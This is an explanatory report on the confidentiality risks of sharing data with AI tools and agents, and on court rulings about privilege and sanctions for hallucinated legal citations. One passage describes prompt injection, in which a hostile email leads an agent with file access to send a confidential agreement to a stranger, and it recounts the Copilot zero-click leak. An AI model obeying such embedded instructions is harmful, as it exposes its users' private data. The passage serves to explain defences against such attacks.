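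Developers can filter out such text before the user sees it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) mentions a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop its models from repeating protected books and news articles. Such a filter works best when the developer knows which texts to block, and the developer won't have listed the manager's agreement. Keeping the agreement out of the training data is much safer.

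The manager could also publish the agreement by accident. Many chatbots let users create a link to a conversation, and anyone with the link can read it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines list shared ChatGPT conversations, after private exchanges appeared in search results. Users had to tick a box to make a chat searchable, but some evidently did not understand what this meant. An employer can prevent this leak by switching off public links.

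### Agents with access to files

Users don't have to paste data into an AI agent, because once they give it access to a folder, it can open whatever files the task requires. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a dispute over whether this counts as disclosure.

Alan Tillman was defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. Airbnb had given him confidential material, including marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert's report, under a protective order (a court order limiting what the parties may do with each other's documents). Before submitting any of it to an AI tool, Tillman had to certify in writing that he could delete it from the tool at the end of the case, that no unauthorised person could see it, and that the environment was secure.

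Tillman gave no such certificate. He kept the files on his own hard drive and let Codex, an OpenAI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, read the folder. "Nothing has been uploaded," he told Airbnb's lawyers in July 2026, although he conceded that the program had reviewed the expert's report. On December 2, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the agent access was the same as submitting the files. She barred Tillman from using any AI program on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move it where his AI tools could not access it and to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. She declined to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case.

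The ruling makes technical sense. Even when an agent runs on the user's computer, the model behind it usually runs on the provider's servers, so the text it reads goes there. A model that ran entirely on Tillman's computer would have kept the text on that computer, though the ban on "any AI-enabled program" seems to cover such a model as well.

Tillman had at least a Business-level account throughout the case, but he told Airbnb that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Few customers could, because a user can delete a conversation and read the provider's promise to erase its copies but cannot inspect the provider's backups.

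Agents also create a risk from outsiders. A model receives both its user's instructions and the material it reads as text, so it may mistake a sentence in an email or on a web page for an instruction from its user. If the manager's agent can read the settlement agreement and send messages, a hostile email might cause it to send the agreement to a stranger, even though the manager did nothing unusual.

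In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files. Aim Security, the security firm that found it, showed that a single email could make Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that such a leak requires an agent to have access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of leak. For example, an agent that summarises contracts could have access to the contracts folder but not to email or the web.

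### When a court orders a provider to hand over chats

A lawsuit can force an AI company to hand over chats from people who aren't involved in the case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how ChatGPT used their work. OpenAI offered to search its logs for conversations involving the publishers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead ordered it to produce 20 million chat logs, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein rejected OpenAI's objection that this would invade users' privacy.

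Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that Wang relied on. The sample came from tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had to de-identify it, and a protective order limits how the other side may use it. Even if OpenAI held only 20 billion logs, a given log had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, Bloomberg Law reported.

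De-identification may not do much to hide who the manager's agreement is about. Removing the former employee's name would leave her job, her illness and the date she left, and a colleague would recognise her from those details. The protective order matters more because it keeps the logs from the public.

Deleting a chat does not always protect its contents either. For several months in 2025, an earlier order in the same case required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with a zero-retention agreement, because it never stored their data.

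A provider can also fail to keep a user's chats secret. In lawsuits over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, victims, their families and the provincial government accuse OpenAI of negligence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the attacker's chat logs despite OpenAI's objections. The chats were central to the case, and the press had already published some of them.

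Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This US law limits when providers can disclose their users' electronic communications. A better argument might still succeed, but users cannot assume that the law protects a chat as it protects an email.

Courts refuse some requests for chatbot records. In *Assini v. Hayward*, plaintiffs in New York subpoenaed OpenAI for a defendant's entire ChatGPT account, including every prompt, upload and answer he had used to draft his court filings. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena in June. The defendant was representing himself, and she held that the law protected his preparation for trial.

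### *United States v. Heppner*

Two legal protections might prevent an opponent in court from obtaining a chat. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) considered whether either applied to a person's exchanges with a public chatbot. He knew of no earlier case that had raised the issue.

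Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to, but he later shared the reports with them. When the FBI searched his home, it seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers argued that the government should not be allowed to read them.

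Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege, and perhaps all three:

- Claude is not a lawyer. This was enough by itself to defeat the claim. Some commentators compare a chatbot to a word processor, but Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either.
- The exchanges were not confidential. Under the privacy policy that Claude's users accepted, Anthropic collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
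- Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice. Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. If they had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent.

The work product claim failed because Heppner had prepared the documents on his own initiative and they did not reveal his lawyers' strategy at the time. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking.

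The provider's terms therefore mattered but did not decide the case. Rakoff quoted a policy from February 2025. A business contract that forbade training and disclosure would have weakened the second ground but not the first. Shorter retention by Anthropic would not have helped, because the government found the documents in Heppner's home.

Heppner's lawyers said that he had typed information they had given him into Claude. In a footnote that may affect more people than the main ruling, Rakoff held that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner had given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On this reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a consumer chatbot to have it explained could lose privilege over the letter itself.

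In May 2026 a jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud and other offences, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025).

### Rulings that protect AI-assisted work

On February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Michigan magistrate judge Anthony Patti (2026) reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Patti denied the request. He held that she could claim work product protection and had not lost it by using ChatGPT. He wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and a person gives up that protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands.

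The company had filed its motion after the deadline, and Patti gave this reasoning only as an alternative ground for denying it. He also noted that no evidence showed that Warner had uploaded the company's confidential documents.

In March, Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) followed *Warner* in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, another employment case with a self-represented plaintiff. She distinguished *Heppner* on two grounds. *Heppner* was a criminal case, whereas the federal rule for civil cases expressly protects material prepared by a party. Heppner had also acted apart from his lawyers, while a self-represented litigant is both party and advocate.

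In June a Texas court extended work-product protection to a company represented by lawyers. Lee and colleagues report that in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Judge Grant Dorfman held that ChatGPT conversations were work product and that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection. He still ordered the company to hand over pages that were not genuine work product and to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

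Lawyers disagree about how much these rulings conflict. Kirkland's *Two Federal Courts Chart Diverging Paths on the Discoverability of LLM Interactions* (2026) calls the question significant and unresolved. Lee and colleagues think the cases differ mainly in their facts, and write that all four civil decisions distinguish *Heppner* because Heppner acted apart from his lawyers. Patti's order in *Warner* can't have done so, since it came a week before Rakoff's written opinion and does not mention the case.

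The judges seem to disagree about more than the facts, and a higher court may eventually have to settle the disagreement. Rakoff held that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality from a provider with such a policy. Dominguez Braswell accepted that public chatbots collect data for training but thought it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy from them anyway, as people do with email. Rakoff also expressly rejected an earlier decision that extended work product protection beyond material prepared by lawyers or at their direction.

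Even a court that protects a party's own notes may require an expert witness to disclose AI prompts. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a federal judge held that an expert's opinions were based partly on the prompts her team had used to select documents for her. The team had not kept a complete record of those prompts. Deleting chats quickly reduces what can leak, but it can also destroy records that someone has a duty to keep.

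### What closes each route

No single measure would protect the manager's agreement from everything.

| Measure | Routes it closes or narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A contract that forbids training | Training, and later reproduction of memorised text | Storage, court orders, hostile instructions |
| Zero or short retention | Theft from the provider, staff review, orders to produce old chats | Copies on the user's own devices |
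| No public links | Accidental publication | Screenshots and copied text |
| Access limits for agents | Reading files the task does not need, obeying hostile instructions | Anything the user sends deliberately |
| A model on the user's own computer | Every route through the provider | A search of that computer, or an agent with internet access |
| Redaction before sending | All routes, for the details removed | Details that identify someone in combination |

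The order in *Morgan* shows what an adequate contract might contain. Nobody in the case may put confidential information into an AI tool unless the contract forbids the provider to store or use the inputs for training. The contract must also forbid disclosure to third parties, except those essential to running the service, who must accept equally strict duties. It must give the user the right to have the information deleted, and the user must keep written proof of all these terms.

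This standard is easier to meet than the one in Tillman's case. A user can show that a contract includes a right to deletion, but cannot personally confirm that the provider has erased every backup, so the provider could break the contract without the user finding out.

Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that the order rules out most, if not all, free and cheap AI tools, and that this disadvantages people without lawyers. Accounts that meet the standard may be available only to organisations, or cost more than an individual can pay. People without access to one could redact the documents or run a small model at home, though both take some skill.

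Redaction also often makes the output less useful. If the manager replaces the employee's name with "the employee" and the sum with "X", a model can still summarise the settlement agreement, but it cannot assess whether the sum is reasonable without knowing the amount, her illness and her length of service.

### How often people share sensitive data

Most published figures come from companies that sell protection against leaks. Harmonic Security, one such company, reported in 2025 that 4.4% of a million prompts and 22% of uploaded files contained sensitive content. A file usually holds far more text than a prompt, which may explain much of the difference.

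The two percentages are shares of prompts and files, not of people. If each prompt had an independent 4.4% chance of containing something sensitive, a worker who sent 20 prompts would have a 59% chance of including sensitive data at least once. But sensitive prompts probably come disproportionately from certain jobs, such as law and finance, so the share of workers involved would be lower than this calculation suggests.

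The figures also don't measure leaks. A prompt with sensitive content does no harm if it goes to a tool the employer has approved for that content. The company decides what counts as sensitive, and a broad definition makes its product look more necessary. Its customers may also be unusual, since firms that buy monitoring software presumably have more secrets than most or worry more about leaks.

There is less independent evidence. King and colleagues, whom Dominguez Braswell cites, are academics with no such product to sell. They note that chatbots' conversational style encourages people to disclose more personal information than they would to a search engine, but this does not show what share of conversations include such disclosures. Court cases document individual leaks in detail but can't show how common leaks are. To measure the rate properly, researchers would need a random sample of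 workers, a fixed definition of confidential data, and a record of which account each prompt went to.

### Do better models make leaks more or less likely?

Better models give people more reason to share confidential data. A weak chatbot might help a manager reword a paragraph of a settlement agreement, but a strong agent can compare the agreement with all the company's other settlements if it can read them. Tillman used ChatGPT to help draft almost every document in his case, and it was useful to him because it had the whole case file.

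Uploading more files could expose more confidential data, even if the share of sensitive files stays the same. Suppose an office uploads 100 files a month and 22 of them are sensitive. If a better tool leads it to upload 300 similar files, 66 will be sensitive. A safeguard would have to stop two thirds of the sensitive files to keep the number at 22.

Models may also become good enough to provide that safeguard. Older filters look for fixed patterns, such as the digits of a credit card number. A language model could recognise that a paragraph with no names or numbers describes an employee's illness. But the check has to happen before the text leaves the company, because if the provider's model flags a document as confidential, the provider already has it. Improvements in small models that run on ordinary computers may therefore matter more for confidentiality than improvements in the largest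 ones.

Some facts about confidentiality are not in the text. A marketing report can look harmless and still be subject to a protective order, and whether an account is suitable depends on a contract the model may not have access to. The company would have to give the filter this information.

False alarms are a problem for filters that block sensitive prompts, as they are when people check for errors. Suppose a filter catches 90% of sensitive prompts and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If 4.4% of prompts are sensitive, then out of 1,000 prompts it stops about 40 sensitive ones and 48 harmless ones. Employees whose harmless requests keep getting blocked may turn to a personal account on their phone, where the company has neither a filter nor a contract.

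## Who is legally responsible for unchecked output

In court, the person who signs a document is responsible for the false statements in it, even if a language model wrote them. Judges have applied this to partners in large firms, to government lawyers and to people representing themselves. A lawyer's firm may share the responsibility. The company that made the model is normally not part of the case.

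### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11, the main rule in American federal courts, anyone who files a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its legal arguments are warranted by existing law. A federal judge in New York held in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that an invented judgment is not existing law. Delaware's Court of Chancery has its own version of Rule 11.

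The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, summarises *Mata*, in which lawyers suing the airline Avianca over a personal injury used ChatGPT for research, partly because their subscription gave them poor access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six judgments that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned these, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to each judge named on a fake opinion.

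Lawyers are responsible for errors in their briefs whether or not anyone used AI. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) describes a California appeal in which the other side said that a brief's fabricated quotations and misstated cases looked AI-generated. The court did not need to determine whether they were, and ordered the lawyer to pay $7,500 because "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief". Judges therefore don't have to decide whether a person or a model invented a false quotation, which is difficult to tell from the text.

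Buying a specialist tool does not remove the duty to check its output. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal research service Westlaw. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

The amount of checking required is less clear. Vaquill quotes Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, as saying that the level of verification "will necessarily depend" on the tool and the task. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new, more specific court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". But the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a special certification for AI use and decided against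 it.

A false citation does not automatically violate Rule 11, because the rule requires a reasonable inquiry, not a perfect result. In the Delaware case, Will held that invented law raises an inference of a violation, which the lawyer can then try to rebut. A lawyer who had read every cited judgment but misunderstood one might well succeed, while one who had read none of them would find it much harder.

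### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

In 2025, New Mexico lawyer Stephen Aarons took on the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. Aarons's brief contained testimony from people who did not exist. In August 2026, the state's Supreme Court ordered him to explain how the false material, including statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt, had got into the brief.

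At the hearing, Justice C. Shannon Bacon asked Aarons whether he watched the news or listened to the radio, and said lawyers' reliance on AI hallucinations was "an above-the-fold story every single day". On September 9 the court held him in contempt for failing to verify the filing, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to the disciplinary board. It also found he had shown "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client". According to The Jerusalem Post, Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake.

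Trusting the output too much was therefore no defence. A lawyer who didn't know about hallucinations might have received some sympathy in early 2023, but by 2026 the justices expected any practising lawyer to know about them. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what the profession knows, so the standard can become stricter without any change in the written rule.

The fine did not help Sandoval. A public defender took over his appeal on September 2, and it was still pending when the court punished his first lawyer. A client in this position has little control over how his lawyer prepares a brief and may be unable to check it.

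### Misdescribed cases in Delaware

The *Perconti* sentence led to a longer dispute. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, had signed the brief, and his corrected version kept false descriptions of real cases. When the other side pointed this out, he wrote to the court on January 29, 2026, insisting that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. He complained that his opponents had not discussed the errors with him before going to the judge, and accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage".

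Will rejected the complaint. She wrote that parties have to confer so they can settle disputes themselves, and that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer has given a court false citations. On February 2 she ruled for Rollo's clients in the underlying dispute over legal fees but kept the question of the AI errors open.

In July she ordered Rollo to provide a timeline showing who had entered the prompts, how the output had reached the brief and how the citation check had worked. His answers showed that he had been leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and had used it to draft and condense arguments. He had first blamed an oversight in a paralegal's check, but later accepted full responsibility.

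Brinsa dates the final ruling to November 13. Rollo had to pay the court $2,500 himself. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) says the court found that he showed a lack of care by failing to verify the brief. Will did not require him to take an AI ethics course, because he had already taken several.

The attempted correction is more troubling than the original mistake. A lawyer who misses an error in a long brief may have been in a hurry. But after January 27 Rollo knew that some descriptions were false, and he could have compared them with the judgments in about an afternoon. Deleting the quotation marks fixed the most visible part of the error and made the rest harder to notice.

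### How judges set the penalty

In several cases, judges have directed much of their criticism at what lawyers did after someone found the error. The table compares six American cases. Vaquill describes *Crabill*, *Fletcher* and *Lnu*. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) concerns a former federal government lawyer who filed a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated rulings.

| Case | Conduct once the error was known | Outcome |
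|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Defended the fake judgments and supplied fake copies | $5,000 fine, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Noticed before a hearing, did not alert the court, then falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest replaced by probation |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | Was not forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
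| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI or apologising | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| *Fivehouse* (2026) | Lacked candour | Public reprimand, because he had already suffered professionally |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026) | Kept the false descriptions, later accepted responsibility | $2,500 |

The courts in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* both indicated that being honest sooner could have reduced the penalty. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted fake cases but left in the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a coverup. The case also has the largest sum, $110,204.38, in Vaquill's count of cases involving American lawyers, although such sums can include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties.

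This gives lawyers a strong reason to admit errors quickly, but a weaker one to check for them before filing. Vaquill found a sum of money recorded in only 158 of 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. The records are incomplete, so the true shares may be higher. Even a direct warning does not always work. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that he would not cite made-up cases again, then cited more at the end of the next sentence.

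### How many cases courts have found

Charlotin's database is the usual source for the size of the problem. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few where AI use was only alleged. It excludes decisions that mention such material only in passing. An entry may record a warning and no penalty. Many of the people involved are not lawyers. In October 2026, the American entries included 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

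The list had passed 1,400 cases by mid-2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 in late November. There were 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models for the decline. He also thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered", although this view has no obvious benefit for sales of the citation checker he has built.

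The decline is probably smaller than it appears in these figures, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. In mid-2026 he told Scientific American that the flow had levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, yet the counts for the first two quarters now exceed 430. The total also rose by 150 between October 10 and late November. Only 117 cases on the list date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those additions must have been older. The third quarter's count of 376 may well grow too.

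Even a complete list would not give an error rate. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = N × e × c

- N is the number of filings that people prepared with AI.
- e is the escape rate, the share of those filings that still contain an error when they reach the court.
- c is the share of the faulty filings that a court notices and discusses at enough length to enter the database.

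Nobody knows the number of AI-assisted filings, e or c. From the first quarter to the third, recorded cases fell by 19%. If the number of AI-assisted filings grew by 25% over the same period, e × c must have fallen by about 35%. Better models or better checking would reduce e, but c may also have fallen. Judges who once wrote two pages about a fake citation may now dismiss it in a sentence, and the list would leave out those cases. Errors like the *Perconti* sentence are also harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist, so a shift towards them would lower the count without making filings more accurate.

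Searching the filings avoids the dependence on c. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) presents a study of millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025, which found no spike in citations that match no real case. Part of the researchers' explanation is that people were already bad at citing. For example, if typing mistakes made 2% of citations invalid and AI added another 0.02 percentage points, the increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between years.

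That result shows that invented cases had not overwhelmed the courts by the end of 2025. It provides little evidence of how often filings misdescribe real cases, because the citations in those filings are valid. Estimating that rate would require people to read a random sample of filings alongside the judgments they cite, which would be slow.

British figures have the same limits. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64% of his entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear, and some cases are only suspected or are disputed. Lee warns that the shares do not show which group makes more mistakes, because that would require knowing how many filings each group prepared with AI. In February 2025, when he knew of only two or three British cases, he expected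 better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

### When several people handled the document

Several lawyers often sign the same brief, including some who may have had little to do with writing it. In *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had violated Rule 11 by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented authorities. It released one of them from further sanctions and punished the other four in proportion to their roles.

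Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers in Delaware's federal court had broken the rules of professional conduct, but the judge imposed the $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

These courts hold that everyone who signs has broken the rule, because otherwise each signer could claim to have relied on the others. When setting the penalty, they consider who wrote the text and who had time to check it. This is a sensible response to the diffusion of responsibility in Le and Kunz's experiments, where people accepted more faulty output when it was unclear whose job it was to check.

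Under the Court of Chancery's Rule 11, a law firm must share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Will therefore asked Richards, Layton & Finger for its written AI policies, how it had told its staff about them, and what training and technical safeguards it had.

According to Brinsa, the firm's policy of July 2025 required an experienced lawyer to check that AI output was correct and complete, and the firm had trained over 200 people in AI ethics by the time Rollo filed the brief. Will accepted this as exceptional circumstances and did not penalise the firm. Under Formal Opinion 512, managers should set clear policies on the use of generative AI, which the firm had also done.

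Sparing such firms gives others a reason to adopt policies and train their staff, but it may also protect a firm whose policy doesn't work. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that a course does not stop people from following bad advice, and the Delaware policy did not work even for the person who knew it best. A court could also require, for example, evidence that the firm allowed time for checking and recorded who had opened each judgment. Such a record would also protect a junior lawyer who had done the work properly.

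Organisations outside the courtroom cannot rely on a signature to settle who is responsible. If an airline's chatbot gives a customer a false refund policy, nobody has certified the answer, and the customer may reasonably assume that the airline knows its own rules. The case for holding the airline responsible is stronger there, because it chose the chatbot, can test it and has the correct policy. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI assistant is in between, because it chooses the assistant and sets the length of appointments, but each doctor makes the decision about the patient.

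### The developer of the model

A court that punishes a false citation has little power over the company whose model produced it. Under the Court of Chancery's Rule 11, a judge can call on a lawyer, a firm or a party to explain a filing, and the developer is none of these. A lawyer or client who wants compensation from the developer would have to bring a separate claim and show, among other things, that the model caused the loss.

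Often nobody can show which product produced the errors. Vaquill examined how the database describes the tool in the 587 American entries involving lawyers. In 321 of them the use of AI is only implied, and in 145 the tool is unidentified. Only 117 name one, most often ChatGPT, with about 57 mentions. Between 30 and 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In *Fletcher* the lawyer listed several sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the errors. Because a model may answer the same question differently the next day, a user who kept no record may be unable to reproduce the false answer.

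A developer can also point to the notice under its chatbot and argue that the user should have checked. The notice seems to have little effect on behaviour, but it does tell users that answers may be wrong. The sanctions rulings strengthen this defence, because if only the lawyer can fulfil the duty to verify output, the developer can argue that the lawyer's failure to do so caused the harm.

There is a good case for holding the developer responsible. The developer has the most control over the error rate, including whether training rewards guessing, and a single change in training can prevent more errors than thousands of careful readers. A company that advertises a tool for legal research also invites lawyers to rely on it, so a small notice seems a poor excuse if the tool often invents cases. The case for developer responsibility is strongest when the buyer is a member of the public who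 has no way to check the answer.

Holding both the lawyer and the developer responsible would avoid choosing between them. The lawyer would still owe the court an accurate filing, and the developer might owe the lawyer compensation if its tool performed worse than advertised. Physical injury may be a clearer basis for a claim than a lawyer's fine. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers harm from defective products, is due to apply from 9 December 2026.

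### Is it fair to blame the reviewer?

The simplest reason to hold a person responsible is that a model cannot pay damages or lose a licence. If the signer of a court filing could blame the model, nobody would be responsible for whether the filing states the law correctly. The signer can also usually find the error, because a lawyer can check a description of a judgment by reading the judgment, regardless of how the error arose.

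The objection is that a human signature can serve to protect everyone else. An employer may buy a tool, double the workload and keep a reviewer whose main function is to take the blame. This is a serious worry because experiments on error-catching show that attentive, well-trained people accept many wrong answers. Some of this checking may be what Bainbridge called an impossible task, and punishing people for failing at it will not improve their performance.

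The strength of the objection depends on what the reviewer could have done. It is weak in the Delaware case because Rollo had the judgments, a staff and, after the first complaint, a list of errors. It is a little stronger for the *Mata* lawyers, whose database gave them limited access to the cases they needed, but they could have left out judgments they could not find. It is stronger still for a local lawyer who receives a brief shortly before the deadline, or for a person without legal training who has never used a legal database.

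The objection is strongest where no independent source exists. In the Spanish study, family doctors often made the same wrong diagnosis as the model even without seeing its suggestion. A doctor who reviews such a suggestion in a ten-minute appointment may sincerely agree with it, and the threat of punishment would not help the doctor find the mistake. Another test might reveal it, but the hospital has to pay for the test and find time for it.

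Under a fair rule, a reviewer's responsibility would depend on whether they had enough time, a source to check against and the authority to reject the output. If any of these was missing, more of the responsibility should move to whoever designed the work. The EU's AI Act takes a step in this direction by naming automation bias in its rules on human oversight. American courts come close to the same result when they reduce a penalty for someone who saw the document late, though they mainly examine the conduct of the lawyers before them and seldom consider the employer's deadlines.

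Blaming junior staff would be worse. The lawyer in *Crabill* blamed someone junior, and the Delaware lawyer did too at first. A paralegal can check that a case exists, but the person who signs the brief decides what it argues and whether there is time to check it again. Making the duty impossible to delegate protects junior staff as well as the court.

### Reasonable care when errors are rare

Better models make it harder to say how much checking is reasonable. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each takes five minutes to check, and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking the brief then costs $750. Even if courts caught every brief with an error and fined the lawyer $3,000, the median in Vaquill's figures, checking would save money only if more than a quarter of such briefs contained an error. A lawyer who considered only the fine would already have little reason to check a good model's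 work.

As the model improves, checking its output becomes harder to justify financially. If one citation in 1,000 is wrong, a lawyer has to check 1,000 on average to find a single error, which takes about 83 hours and costs $25,000. Yin and colleagues' result about bonuses applies to penalties too, because a penalty that depends only on errors has to grow as errors become rarer. Suspension and lost reputation cost lawyers far more than $3,000 and probably do more than fines to keep them checking.

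The sum also leaves out the harm a false citation does to people other than the lawyer who files it. In Delaware, the opposing lawyers had to find the errors twice, and the judge spent months dealing with the consequences. A client may lose an appeal. The duty to verify makes lawyers take this harm into account, so a court has good reason to require more checking than lawyers would choose for their own benefit.

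Courts need not demand the same checking for everything. Software can confirm within minutes that 30 cited cases exist and contain the quoted words. Once such a check is quick and widely available, a lawyer who skips it is hard to excuse, however accurate the model is. Reading each judgment to see whether it supports the argument takes longer. A court might reasonably expect a lawyer to read every case that the argument depends on, and be more forgiving about a minor one. Formal Opinion 512 seems to allow this, since the verification it requires depends on the tool and the task.

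*Farris* suggests that courts would, for now, resist a lawyer's argument that a tool with a long record of accurate answers needs no checking at all. The lawyer would also need an audit to show that the answers had been accurate, since filings that drew no complaint may have gone unchecked.

Rejecting advice from a very accurate model could also be legally risky. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis in 95% of cases and a doctor does so in 85%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the model is right about 77% of the time. A patient harmed because the doctor dismissed a correct suggestion could argue that a careful doctor would have taken it more seriously. Lawyers may face a similar complaint if they miss a decisive precedent that an inexpensive tool would have found.

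If courts judged doctors only by the result, a doctor could be blamed for following the model when it was wrong and for overruling it when it was right. Following an accurate model would then be the safest course, because the doctor would be wrong less often and would more often have made the same choice as other doctors. That would remove much of the reason for having a doctor review the model's suggestions. Courts could avoid this by looking at how the doctor handled disagreements with the model. A doctor who ordered another test, or recorded a specific finding that did not fit the model's diagnosis, would have acted with care even if the model turned out to be right.
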